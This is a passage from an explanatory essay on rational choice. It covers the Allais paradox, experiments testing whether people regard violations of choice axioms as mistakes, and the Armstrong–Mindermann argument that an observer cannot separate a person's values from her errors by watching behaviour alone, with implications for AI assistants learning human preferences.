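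The table shows why someone might change his mind. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in Gambles 1 and 2, and the same in Gambles 3 and 4, so they seem to give no reason to choose either gamble in a pair. If we cover the last column, the two choices are identical.

But the original answers can also be defended. A person who takes Gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 has given up a guaranteed million, and she may regret it for the rest of her life. If she draws ticket 1 after taking Gamble 4, she gets nothing, as she probably expected. So getting nothing may be worse for her in Gamble 2 than in Gamble 4, even though the first column lists both outcomes as "nothing".

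Suppose she values a million at 1 and five million at 1.2. Gamble 4 is then worth 0.12 to her and Gamble 3 only 0.11. Gamble 2 is worth 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1, or 1.01, slightly more than Gamble 1, which is worth 1. But if she values getting nothing after giving up a certain million at −2, Gamble 2 falls to 0.99. She then prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as Allais expected, while still maximising expected utility.

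### The traveller who stays at home

This defence works almost too well. If we may redescribe what people get whenever their choices seem inconsistent, nobody need ever be inconsistent. John Broome sets out the problem in *Can a Humean Be Moderate?* (1993), using a traveller who makes three choices about his holidays:

- Offered Rome or a mountaineering trip, he chooses Rome, because mountains frighten him.
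- Offered Rome or staying at home, he stays at home, because sightseeing bores him.
- Offered the mountains or staying at home, he chooses the mountains, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay behind.

A man seems to prefer home to Rome, Rome to the mountains, and the mountains to home. He says that staying home is cowardly if he has turned down the mountains but not if he has turned down Rome, so he counts these as different options. He therefore has four options to rank instead of three, and his ranking has no cycle. From best to worst, the options are staying home after turning down Rome, going to Rome, going to the mountains, and staying home after turning down the mountains.

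Most people would accept this, because a man can reasonably care about whether he is a coward. But the gym member could similarly insist that belonging to C when the alternative was A is a different outcome from belonging to C when the alternative was B. Her preferences would then no longer form a cycle. Anyone else could remove a cycle the same way, so nobody could break the rule against cyclic preferences, and we couldn't use it to judge who is rational.

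Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice is such a difference, but the mere fact that A was the alternative is not. So we have to decide which differences are worth caring about before we can apply transitivity. That is a judgement about ends, like Parfit's judgement that the fact that a pain falls on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

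A follower of Hume will want to avoid such judgements, and can try asking whether the traveller does care about the difference, rather than whether he should. We can believe him if he has always been ashamed of his timidity, but we may suspect that he made up this concern if he first mentions cowardice when a friend points out the cycle. This gives the rule some content, because most people don't care which gym they turned down, and would admit it.

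Preferences that look inconsistent can be consistent if the person has unusual concerns. Someone who sincerely cared which gym she had turned down, for example, would be consistent, and we could object only that this isn't worth caring about. So an observer who calls a set of preferences inconsistent is relying either on what the person herself regards as the same option or on a view about which ends make sense. In the first case, the observer is holding her to her own standards. In the second, the observer has already assumed that some ends are irrational, so the inconsistency can't be independent evidence that they are.

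### Showing people their own inconsistencies

If her own standards matter, it makes sense to show her the clash and ask what she thinks of it. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reviews several experiments that did this. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon spent about half an hour discussing principles of choice with business executives, and most of their choices fitted the principles either from the start or after the discussion. But later researchers worried that an experimenter might unintentionally steer people in a discussion that long.

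In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked 29 people hypothetical questions like Allais's, then gave each person a written argument against the answers he or she had chosen. Afterwards, the most common pattern of answers still broke independence. In a second experiment, people read arguments for both sides before choosing. Most followed independence in Allais's problem, yet they rated the argument against it as more convincing.

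In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tried to let people judge their own choices. They first asked 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, which of several rules they wanted to follow. If a participant accepted transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters could pay her according to A without letting her choose between A and C. Participants also considered the opposite of each rule, such as one that would give her C instead of A in the same situation. They accepted the six standard rules about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time.

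Participants then chose between gambles with prizes of up to $30. Those who had accepted a rule broke it in 30% of cases, and those who had not accepted it broke it in 24%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each rule they had accepted next to their choices that broke it. The participants could change the choices, give up the rule, or leave both unchanged.

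Of the four rules not yet explained, consistency means giving the same answer when the same question comes up twice. Irrelevance of alternatives means that adding a third option that the person doesn't choose should not change her choice between the first two. Branch independence means that if two gambles have a part in common, replacing that part with the same new one in both should not change her choice. Dominance means preferring one gamble to another if, for any amount, it gives a better chance of winning more than that amount.

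Participants responded to 468 conflicts as follows:

| Rule | Changed their choices | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevance of alternatives | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 47% | 13% | 37% |

(In the remaining cases, they changed both the rule and their choices, or changed their choices and were still inconsistent.)

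When people resolved a conflict between a rule and their choices, they usually sided with the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards, but they don't claim that all are.

The figure for transitivity is less impressive than it looks. According to the appendix to Nielsen and Rehbeck's paper, 32 of the 41 conflicts came from repeated choices between one gamble and slightly different sums of money. A participant might take $14.50 instead of the gamble, then take the gamble instead of $15. Since she would rather have $15 than $14.50, this is a cycle, but it probably means only that she found the choice difficult and wavered. Participants corrected 22 of these 32 conflicts. Only the other nine came from gambles designed to produce cycles for a reason, such as wanting to avoid regret.

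The appendix also includes a smaller version of Allais's problem. Participants chose between $10 for certain and an 80% chance of $13.50. They also chose between a 25% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $13.50, which is the first choice with both probabilities divided by four. Among those who had accepted independence, 37 violated it here, typically by choosing the certain $10 in the first case and the 20% chance of $13.50 in the second. When they saw the conflict, 11 changed their choices to fit the rule, 4 gave up the rule and 21 changed neither.

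The results for dominance suggest that some of those 21 people may have failed to understand what was wrong with their choices, rather than disagreed with independence. One gamble paid $9.75 with a probability of 85%, $9 with 5% and $1.25 with 10%. The other paid $9.75 with a probability of 90%, $1.50 with 5% and $1.25 with 5%. The second is better because it moves five percentage points from $1.25 to $1.50 and another five from $9 to $9.75. Many people miss this because they compare the two lists line by line and see $9 next to $1.50. Dominance was the most popular of the six rules, and it is hard to imagine a considered objection to it in this case. Yet participants left 49% of these conflicts alone and gave up the rule in 21%, so some of them must not have understood the mistake.

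Misunderstanding can also lead people to change their choices to fit a rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the independence part of the experiment online with 500 people. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, but those who had accepted the *opposite* of independence changed their choices to fit that rule just as often. Participants with below-average scores on a test of careful thinking changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they gave up independence, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. So some people may have been following whatever rule they were shown.

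Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a new preregistered experiment on irrelevance of alternatives with 451 people. They confirm that people say they want to follow the standard rules. But they find good evidence that people see their violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, irrelevance of alternatives and transitivity. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more demanding rules even when someone points them out. That wouldn't explain the result for consistency, which is the simplest rule. One possible reason for that result is that the original experiment had only seven conflicts with the opposite of consistency for comparison.

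### Intentional violations

Asking people to consider silly opposites of the standard rules may make the standard rules look better. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) therefore left out the opposites in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. They also called the rules "choice assistants" and let participants revise all their choices about a rule together, whether or not they had broken it. The 237 participants in Bonn accepted dominance 83% of the time, transitivity 68%, consistency 54% and branch independence 40%.

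Herweg and colleagues chose gambles that give people a reason to break the rules. In one pair, both gambles offered a 20% chance of €30, but the first also offered a 42% chance of €9 and the second only a 38% chance, so the first dominates the second. But a single draw settled both, and whenever the second gamble paid €30, the first paid nothing. Someone who dreads finding out that she has just missed €30 might prefer the second gamble even though she knows its odds are slightly worse. In an earlier experiment with prizes of £10 and £3, 42% of 90 people chose the second gamble.

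They called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and intentional if she ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Of the 240 violations that fit either definition, 70% were intentional. The intentional share was 45% for dominance, 73% for transitivity, 75% for consistency and 91% for branch independence.

Much of the difference between this result and Nielsen and Rehbeck's seemingly opposite one comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck counted only people who had accepted a rule at the start, which left out the people most likely to disagree with it. When Herweg and colleagues did the same, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule, to 13% for dominance, 43% for transitivity, 45% for consistency and 63% for branch independence.

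Their own classification may err in the other direction. It would count someone as an intentional violator if she turned down a rule because she didn't follow the explanation, broke it without noticing and then changed nothing. Participants changed their minds about the rule in 29% of the intentional cases, so they weren't all leaving their choices unchanged. But in the other 71%, it is hard to tell whether they held to their choice out of conviction or lack of interest.

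Regret doesn't seem to be the main explanation either. Herweg and colleagues showed the same gambles to another 112 people as plain lists of prizes and probabilities, which hid that one draw settled both gambles. Nobody broke dominance, but for the other three rules, between 71% and 87% of the clear cases were still intentional. These people were probably not worried about missing a particular prize on a particular draw.

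### Whether the experiments persuade people

All of these experiments share a difficulty. People may not see that they have broken a rule unless researchers explain it, but if researchers do explain it, people may go along with it because an expert seems to approve. Benjamin and colleagues add that a rule is simple and attractive in the abstract, while the reasons for breaking it, such as the prospect of regret, occur to people only when they think about a particular choice.

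They tried to reduce the problem in their own experiment by never stating the rules. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments for retirement, and 237 came back a few weeks later to do it again. The students faced the same decisions in seven layouts. For example, one layout showed a gamble with two stages, and another showed the overall chances. If a student chose differently, the researchers showed her both choices and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify it, which is in effect the question that Broome's traveller raises.

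Among the students who came twice, inconsistencies between layouts fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible, and intransitive choices fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Students changed their choices 46% of the time when the choices clashed but only 1.9% of the time when they were already consistent, so they weren't simply changing whatever the researchers asked about. Still, students may have taken the question itself as a hint that something was wrong. Benjamin and colleagues concede that they worded it badly, by telling students that they had chosen one option "but" another elsewhere.

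When students revised their choices, they said in 46% of cases that they had made a mistake, and in another 38% that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues treat both answers as support for the rules, arguing that thinking helped people understand their preferences. They may be right, but a person whose wants change during an hour of questions may be forming a preference instead of discovering one. When students kept choices that clashed, they said in 57% of cases that the two situations really were different, and in 25% that some of the options were equally good.

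The students broke one rule as often at the end as at the beginning, in about 14% of possible cases. It required them to make the same investment at fifty whether or not they had turned down a safe option at thirty-five. Breaking it is very like distinguishing, as the traveller does, between staying at home after turning down the mountains and staying at home after turning down Rome. But about as many students became more cautious after turning down the safe option as became bolder, and the one explanation that Benjamin and colleagues tested, in which people judge their winnings against what they gave up, didn't fit the data. So we can't conclude that the students cared about what they had given up.

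Other experimenters have avoided persuasion by not mentioning consistency. In a study by Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman, which Benjamin and colleagues describe, people could revise some of their earlier gambles. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with expected utility, the average rose from 0.68 to 0.76. At least some inconsistency therefore disappears when people reconsider their choices.

Inconsistent preferences are most plausibly slips when the rule they break is easy to understand and the person has no reason to break it, as when someone chooses $14.50 over a gamble but chooses the same gamble over $15. The case is much weaker for violations of independence. Some people who keep breaking independence have thought about it and disagree with it, as Allais did, but others are confused or tired, and no experiment has separated these groups well enough to measure their sizes. The share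 who appear to disagree ranges from a small minority to a large majority, depending on who counts as disagreeing and how researchers ask.

### Which preference has to go

Even if the gym member regards her cycle as a mistake, she still has to decide which of her three preferences to change. Dietrich and colleagues make this point about economists who want to help people avoid errors. If someone prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, transitivity requires changing at least one of those preferences but doesn't determine which. To call a particular preference the error, we would need to know that something went wrong when the person formed it.

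The same is true of Savage. He restored consistency by giving up his preference for Gamble 4, but he could equally have decided that Gamble 2 was worth the risk. A cautious person might prefer the first solution and a bolder one the second, and either would satisfy independence.

Becoming consistent doesn't guarantee that a person has found out what she really prefers. Among the students who faced the same sums of money in both of Benjamin and colleagues' sessions, 72.5% of first choices matched between sessions, and 77.7% matched after all the revisions. Although the students had removed most of their inconsistencies in each session, some had apparently reached one consistent set of preferences in the first session and another in the second.

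An inconsistent set of beliefs must contain at least one false belief, but an inconsistent set of preferences need not involve a bad value. A preference between gyms is not itself a value. It results from several values and from the way she combines them. She wants a gym that is near, cheap and well equipped, and there is nothing wrong with wanting any of those things. Her preferences form a cycle because, when she compares two gyms, she counts the respects in which each is better and ignores how much better it is. If she decided how many extra minutes of travel were worth a dollar saved, and how much better equipment was worth, she could give each gym a total score and the cycle would disappear. She would still want everything she wanted at the start, but she would now have weights for combining those wants.

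Values also aren't inconsistent just because they compete. The gym member wants to be fit and to sing in a choir, and on Tuesdays she can't do both. If she goes to choir practice because she prefers it, she gives up something she values, but she doesn't contradict herself. If she goes to the gym the next week, it may only be because she heard that the rehearsal was for the tenors, though an observer who saw both choices might think she had contradicted herself.

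## Why behaviour alone cannot separate mistakes from values

An observer who saw every choice the gym member made would eventually hear about the tenors' rehearsal. But there is a proof that even a complete record of her behaviour, including what she would do in situations she never meets, wouldn't show which of her choices were mistakes and which were what she wanted.

### Revealed preference

Economists have a standard way of inferring preferences from choices, called revealed preference. If a person picks one option when she could have had another, she reveals that she prefers the first. Paul Samuelson developed this idea so that economists could study what people buy without guessing what they are thinking.

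If choices are the only measure of what people want, a gym member who stays at home when she could have gone out prefers her sofa. If she protests that she wanted to go, the economist can answer that she wanted to stay in more. A woman who drinks petrol because she thinks it is gin has likewise revealed a preference for petrol. Under this rule, nobody can fail to get what they want.

People can still be inconsistent. Suppose one week a gym visit costs $5 and a cinema ticket $10, and a woman buys one visit and three tickets for $35. The next week the prices swap, and she buys three visits and one ticket, again for $35. Each week, the other week's combination would have cost only $25, so her choices imply that she prefers each combination to the other. Economists test for such inconsistencies with the generalised axiom of revealed preference.

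*Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) points out that a clash can be read in two ways. Her preferences may have stayed the same while she pursued them badly, or she may have chosen perfectly both times and changed her preferences in between. An economist can use prices and purchases to measure the waste in the first case, but nobody can observe a change of preference directly. The first reading is therefore more convenient, but not necessarily true. A woman who stays on the sofa every evening is consistent, so the axiom gives no reason to suspect a mistake.

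Companies that study their customers have met the same difficulty. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, recount that Netflix once held a contest based on customers' DVD ratings but found that what people watched was more useful to its business. They also cite a study showing that behaviour can mislead too, because some people clicked on links when they couldn't find the information they wanted. A system that counted every click as a preference would have given them more of what was frustrating them.

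### Planner, reward and policy

To allow for failure, we have to separate what a person wants from how she tries to get it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) does this with three terms. A person's policy, π, is what she would do in every situation she could be in. Her reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much she values it. Her planner, p, is whatever turns R into π, including all her reasoning, biases and bad habits, so p(R) = π. The observer sees π and wants to know R.

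Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer knows the policy perfectly. Even so, for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy. With this planner, a person who loves fitness, one who hates it and one with a passion for bottle tops would all behave in the same way.

Three explanations of the gym member's evenings show how far apart the possible rewards can be:

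| Explanation | Reward for staying in | Reward for going | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the sofa and plans well | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher reward |
| She wants the gym and always does the opposite of what serves her | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lower reward |
| She wants nothing and acts by habit | 0 | 0 | Stays in, whatever the rewards |

In the first explanation she always succeeds, and in the second she always fails. In the third she has nothing to fail at.

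Asking her what she wants would not settle which explanation is right, because her answer is also behaviour and so is already part of the policy. The full version of the first explanation assigns a reward of 1 to whatever she does in any situation and 0 to everything else. If she says "I want to get fit", then under this explanation, saying so is what she most wants to do at that moment. The other two explanations can account for her answer just as easily.

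This matters to anyone who has to act on her behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann define an assistant's "regret" as how far it falls short of the best it could have done, measured by her true reward. Using a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever the assistant does, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half the worst possible. Since every reward fits her behaviour, the assistant can't rule that one out by watching her.

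A single decision shows where the half comes from. Suppose the assistant can either drive her to the gym or leave her alone, and one of these is worth 1 to her and the other −1, but the assistant can't tell which. If it chooses wrongly, she ends up 2 worse off than she could have been, which is the worst possible regret. If it tosses a coin, she gets 0 on average instead of 1, so its regret is 1, half the worst possible. No other way of choosing guarantees less. This is a bound on the worst case, and doesn't measure how often an assistant would do that badly.

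Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves rewards somewhat uncertain, even when people choose perfectly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this problem in economics and machine learning. Suppose we add five points to the gym member's rewards when she enters the gym and subtract five, adjusted for the delay, when she leaves. Her best course of action stays the same, so we can't tell from her behaviour whether her rewards include those points. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), changes of this kind are the only ones we can't detect from behaviour, provided that the person follows a standard model of optimal choice and we know how much she discounts the future.

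An observer can often reduce that uncertainty by watching the same person in different environments. Rawat and Rust report a proof that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine her rewards, up to a constant. But the proof assumes that she chooses well in both. Without that assumption, more environments don't help, because she could be choosing badly in all of them.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

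Most people would find it absurd to say that she wants to go to the gym and always does the opposite of what serves her. Scientists also face endless hypotheses that fit their data, and they choose among them partly by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple hypotheses doesn't separate mistakes from values.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The argument has three steps:

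1. Any planner and reward that fit her behaviour are enough to reproduce it, since we can run the planner on the reward. So no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A few extra lines of code turn a description of her behaviour into any of the three explanations in the table. For the third, they say "do this, whatever the reward". For the first, they say "the reward is 1 for doing this and 0 otherwise, so take the highest".
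3. So all three explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be.

Reversing every sign in the sensible explanation gives another explanation that fits the same behaviour. In the earlier calculation, the gym member values the health from a visit at 8 and the effort at −6, and halves whatever lies in the future, so on Monday she plans to go the next day, but on Tuesday she stays in. If she instead valued the health at −8 and the effort at +6, and her planner reversed both signs before doing the same calculation, she would make the same plan on Monday and break it on Tuesday.

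The reversal adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so we can't use simplicity to tell a woman who wants to be fit from one who wants to be unfit. An assistant that accepted the reversed explanation would try to keep her tired and unhealthy.

The result is limited because the length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character 0 and every other explanation is very long. The lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them, but that amount can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list take little code. "Reasonable" has no agreed definition, but ordinary programming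 languages seem to qualify, and anyone who built a language to favour the sensible explanation would first have to know which explanation was sensible.

Other measures of simplicity don't seem to do better. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch an argument that the problem remains if we count a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three explanations in the table, but we could still say that she acts by habit in some situations and does exactly what she wants in the rest, and adjust the mixture until the planner and the reward matched in complexity.

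They also think the sensible explanation is much more complex than its rivals, but they argue for this only informally. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of a person's biases would have to include how large this effect is for her and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

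Some of this information isn't in her behaviour, because it depends on who is judging. American and Indian observers have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people judge their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one. That is weak evidence, since a simple theory can be hard to find. Not much of the argument depends on it, though, because if the sensible explanation were as simple as the others, it would tie with them, and it would still tie with its mirror image.

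Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds both of the remaining tens, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the odds that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. Her call fits both explanations, though knowing what she was thinking might help to tell them apart.

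If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called because she expected to win or to lose. But this works only if the labels in the code accurately describe what it does, and brains have no labels. Someone would have to decide which activity in Alice's brain counted as wanting, probably by looking at the behaviour it usually led to.

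### Charity

The philosopher Donald Davidson approached a similar problem through language. Suppose a ketch sails past and a companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands.) The companion may have misjudged the boat, or he may use the word "yawl" for what others call a ketch. We need to know what his words mean to find out what he believes, and vice versa.

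Davidson argued that we can begin interpreting a speaker only by assuming that he is mostly right about what is in front of him and mostly consistent, which is known as the principle of charity. He thought we have no choice about this, because if no interpretation makes a creature largely rational, we have no grounds for saying that it has beliefs or desires.

Armstrong and Mindermann hold that observation can't rule out the woman who always does the opposite of what serves her. Davidson would deny that she is possible. A desire to be fit is partly a tendency to do what one thinks will make one fit, so a state that always led her to do the opposite wouldn't be that desire. The same reasoning would rule out the reverse case, a woman who wants to be unfit but always does what she thinks will make her fit.

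The explanation that the woman wants the sofa is harder to exclude, because it makes her perfectly rational. If charity meant only making people out to be as rational as possible, we would have to accept that kind of explanation for everyone. But Davidson also thought that we have to find a person's aims intelligible, and the full version of the explanation makes hers hard to understand. On that version, she wanted to buy the membership, wanted never to use it, and wanted to tell her friends that she felt guilty, each for its own sake.

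Not everyone accepts that the assumptions we need to interpret people determine what is in their minds. Perhaps a brain injury could leave someone's desires intact but reverse their effect on her actions, even if nobody could ever find out. Charity also depends on what the interpreter finds intelligible, which might be different for a machine or someone from another culture. But if Davidson is right, nobody could find people completely irrational, because people need a good deal of rationality to have any desires they could frustrate.

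### Adding assumptions about how people fail

To infer what someone wants from their behaviour, an observer has to make assumptions about what counts as rational or which aims are likely. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". Gorman and Armstrong give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. People make many such assumptions without noticing, and they share enough of them to agree fairly often about what somebody wants.

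In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built some assumptions of this kind into a computer model. They were worried about cases like that of a man who smokes every day but wishes he could quit. A program that treats his lapses as preferences might predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values.

Their model allows for two kinds of failure besides random error. A person can have false beliefs, and she can discount the future hyperbolically, so that a day's delay matters more when the payoff is near. A simple version of hyperbolic discounting divides a payoff by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Like the gym member's present bias, such discounting can lead her to plan one thing and then do another.

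In the examples, a person walks through a small town to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to a nearer branch. Under the model, she therefore probably prefers the cafe and didn't foresee the temptation, unless her choices are very random. She can't prefer the cafe by much, or she would have walked past the shop. Beth goes to the same cafe by a longer route that avoids the shop. She may have known the doughnuts would tempt her, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop on that route without knowing it was closed.

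In one case, someone eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the cafe once, taking Beth's long way round on the cafe trip. Going by the number of visits, she prefers doughnuts. The model instead gives a 59% probability that she prefers the cafe, because the detour makes more sense if she was avoiding temptation. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54% thought she preferred the cafe.

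With a margin of error of seven percentage points, 54% doesn't clearly favour the cafe, though it is far from what we would expect if people simply counted choices. In another experiment, with 120 people who had already seen evidence that the walker liked the cafe, the most popular explanations of both routes involved temptation. Because the walker was fictional, the participants' answers could show only that the model reasons somewhat as people do, not that it was right about her. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

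*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the method to AI agents and allows for more kinds of failure, including short-sighted planning and a tendency to repeat the last action. It estimates these together with the agents' preferences, because a habit that the model leaves out could look like something the agent wants.

Assumptions like these would help with the gym member. If we assume that she mostly pursues what she values but may give in to temptation and misjudge her future self, the membership she bought in January is evidence that she wants to be fit, and her evenings on the sofa are evidence of how strong the temptation is. But the attendance record is also consistent with a woman who always does the opposite of what she values, and only our assumptions rule her out.

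### Testing whether a choice could be better

Economists who want to help people need to know which choices to correct. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information as the person, full knowledge of the person's objectives and perfect reasoning would have chosen differently. They avoid the word "mistake" because a rule of thumb can save enough effort to be worth using, even if a perfect reasoner would do better.

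Bernheim and colleagues describe three ways a decision can go wrong. People may misunderstand their options or the consequences, they may fail to pick the best option by their own standards, or they may have the wrong objective. They doubt that evidence could prove the third. Suppose we think a man drinks too much lemonade. We might show that he has overlooked the effect on his health or is wrong about the risk. But if he knows all the consequences and thinks the pleasure is worth it, we have no further facts to give him.

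Bernheim and colleagues compared three tests for improvable choices, using more than 4,000 participants. In a typical question, people chose between a certain sum and a gamble on $30. When the gamble had a 50% chance of winning, it was worth $15 on average, and the certain sum was either $14 or $16. Someone who cared only about average winnings would take the certain sum half the time, but participants took it 74% of the time. They also tended to take more risk when both options were less likely to pay, as in the smaller version of Allais's problem.

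The first test checks whether people understand the options. Participants filled in tables of the prizes and probabilities, and got 11% of them wrong. But people who filled in the table correctly were, if anything, more cautious, taking the certain sum 75% of the time, compared with 67% for the others. So this test gives no reason to think their caution came from misunderstanding.

The second test is to ask people how confident they are and treat low confidence as a sign of a poor choice. The third is to give them similar-looking questions without any risk, such as a choice between $16 and "0.5 × $30", where one answer is plainly better. If people show the same pattern of choices there, it may come from bad reasoning instead of a dislike of risk.

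The second and third tests gave conflicting results, with the bolder choices improvable by the second and the cautious ones by the third. Neither test was very reliable. People often reported low confidence only because they didn't know whether the gamble would pay off, and the pattern in the riskless questions became much weaker once Bernheim and colleagues excluded participants who hadn't realised there was no risk. The first test is more reliable but narrow, and it missed many clearly wrong choices in the riskless questions.

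Even those clear errors are errors only if people would rather have $16 than $15. That is a very safe assumption, but the experimenters made it themselves rather than inferring it from people's behaviour.

By the first test, many of the health club members in DellaVigna and Malmendier's study probably made improvable choices, since they seem to have been wrong about how often they would go. A member who correctly predicted her attendance and joined anyway would not count as having made an improvable choice under this test.

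### How much different assumptions settle

Several recent results show how much an observer can learn about a person's values if he makes a particular assumption about how she chooses. Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, consider a set of four choices that fits the woman comparing three gyms. She picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and when all three are on offer she picks A. No single ranking explains this, but three well-known theories of imperfect choice do:

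- **Shortlisting.** She rejects C at once whenever B is on offer, then picks her favourite of what remains. She ranks the gyms C, A, B.
- **Limited attention.** She overlooks A when the choice is between A and C, and overlooks C when she sees all three. She ranks them A, B, C.
- **Too much choice.** She considers only A when the choice is between A and B, and also when she sees all three. (In this theory, people may overlook options in a long list that they would notice in a short one.) She ranks them B, C, A.

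Each explanation implies a different favourite gym. Akgün and Gerasimou find that 12 versions of the first theory fit the four choices perfectly, as do 11 of the second and 6 of the third.

Economists sometimes try to stay neutral between such theories. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) describes a cautious rule that counts one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. This rule ranks A above B and B above C, which matches the second explanation. If either of the other explanations is true, the ranking is wrong. However, according to *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, if people's attention depends on prices in a particular way, an economist can work out how well off their choices leave them by watching what they do as prices change.

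In other cases, the observer can assume what people want and work out what they believe. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game. With that assumption and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers estimated what players believed about serving to each side, and concluded that some played badly because those beliefs were distorted. The assumption is reasonable for professionals, but it might fail for a father playing his eight-year-old. Rawat and Rust note that little work exists so far on inferring what people want when they are only partly rational.

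People may also choose badly because they are still learning what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, compare two assumptions about such a person, both of which rule out someone who never learns. If we assume only that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, we can eventually do about as well as she does by copying her latest choice, but we can't reliably learn how much she values the alternatives. If we assume instead that her own estimates become accurate, and that she picks an option more often the more she values it, according to a known formula, we can recover those values too, once we fix a scale.

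In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether an observer can detect a bias from a person's actions alone. Suppose half of a woman's workouts go well, but she remembers 40% of the bad ones as good. She will think that 70% of her workouts go well (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5). She will then behave just like an unbiased woman whose workouts do go well 70% of the time, so an observer who sees only which workouts the two women choose can only guess which of them is biased.

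Intervening can help separate mistakes from values if a person's bias depends on what she already believes. An observer could make her favourite workout go badly many times in a row. An unbiased person would give it up, while someone who explains away bad sessions because she is sure the workout is good would carry on. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of bad sessions can distinguish the two people almost perfectly, provided the biased one is confident enough at the start. But the method requires spoiling people's workouts, and it can fail if the bias stays the same whatever the person believes.

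The same difficulty arises with AI. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, study an AI adviser that may misread the list of options before recommending one. Several preferences can usually explain its recommendations, so it could agree with its user every time and still have different preferences. An observer can recover both its preferences and its misreadings if the adviser never perceives one list as containing another when it doesn't. Kops and Tsakas point out that the same mathematics applies to any adviser, including a human one.

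### Failing at what?

HumaneAutomation's argument starts from the premise that people systematically fail to get what they want. A machine could not learn this just by watching us. It could learn that a woman paid for a year's gym membership and went nine times. But to call that a failure, it would also have to assume that she wanted to be fit, and her behaviour fits just as well with her preferring to spend her evenings on the sofa.

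A machine that reports that humans are bad at getting what they want must already have a view of what they want. It may have acquired this view from human writing, in which people constantly explain one another's behaviour, but experiments are needed to find out what language models actually assume about us. The view may well be right, but the machine can't judge that a person has failed without first assuming something about that person's values.

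## What language models assume about human rationality

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (2025), Liu, Geng and colleagues tested what language models assume about people by having the models predict people's choices. They used five models from 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3. They gave the models 9,831 problems from an earlier experiment in which people chose between two gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, and asked which gamble a person would take.

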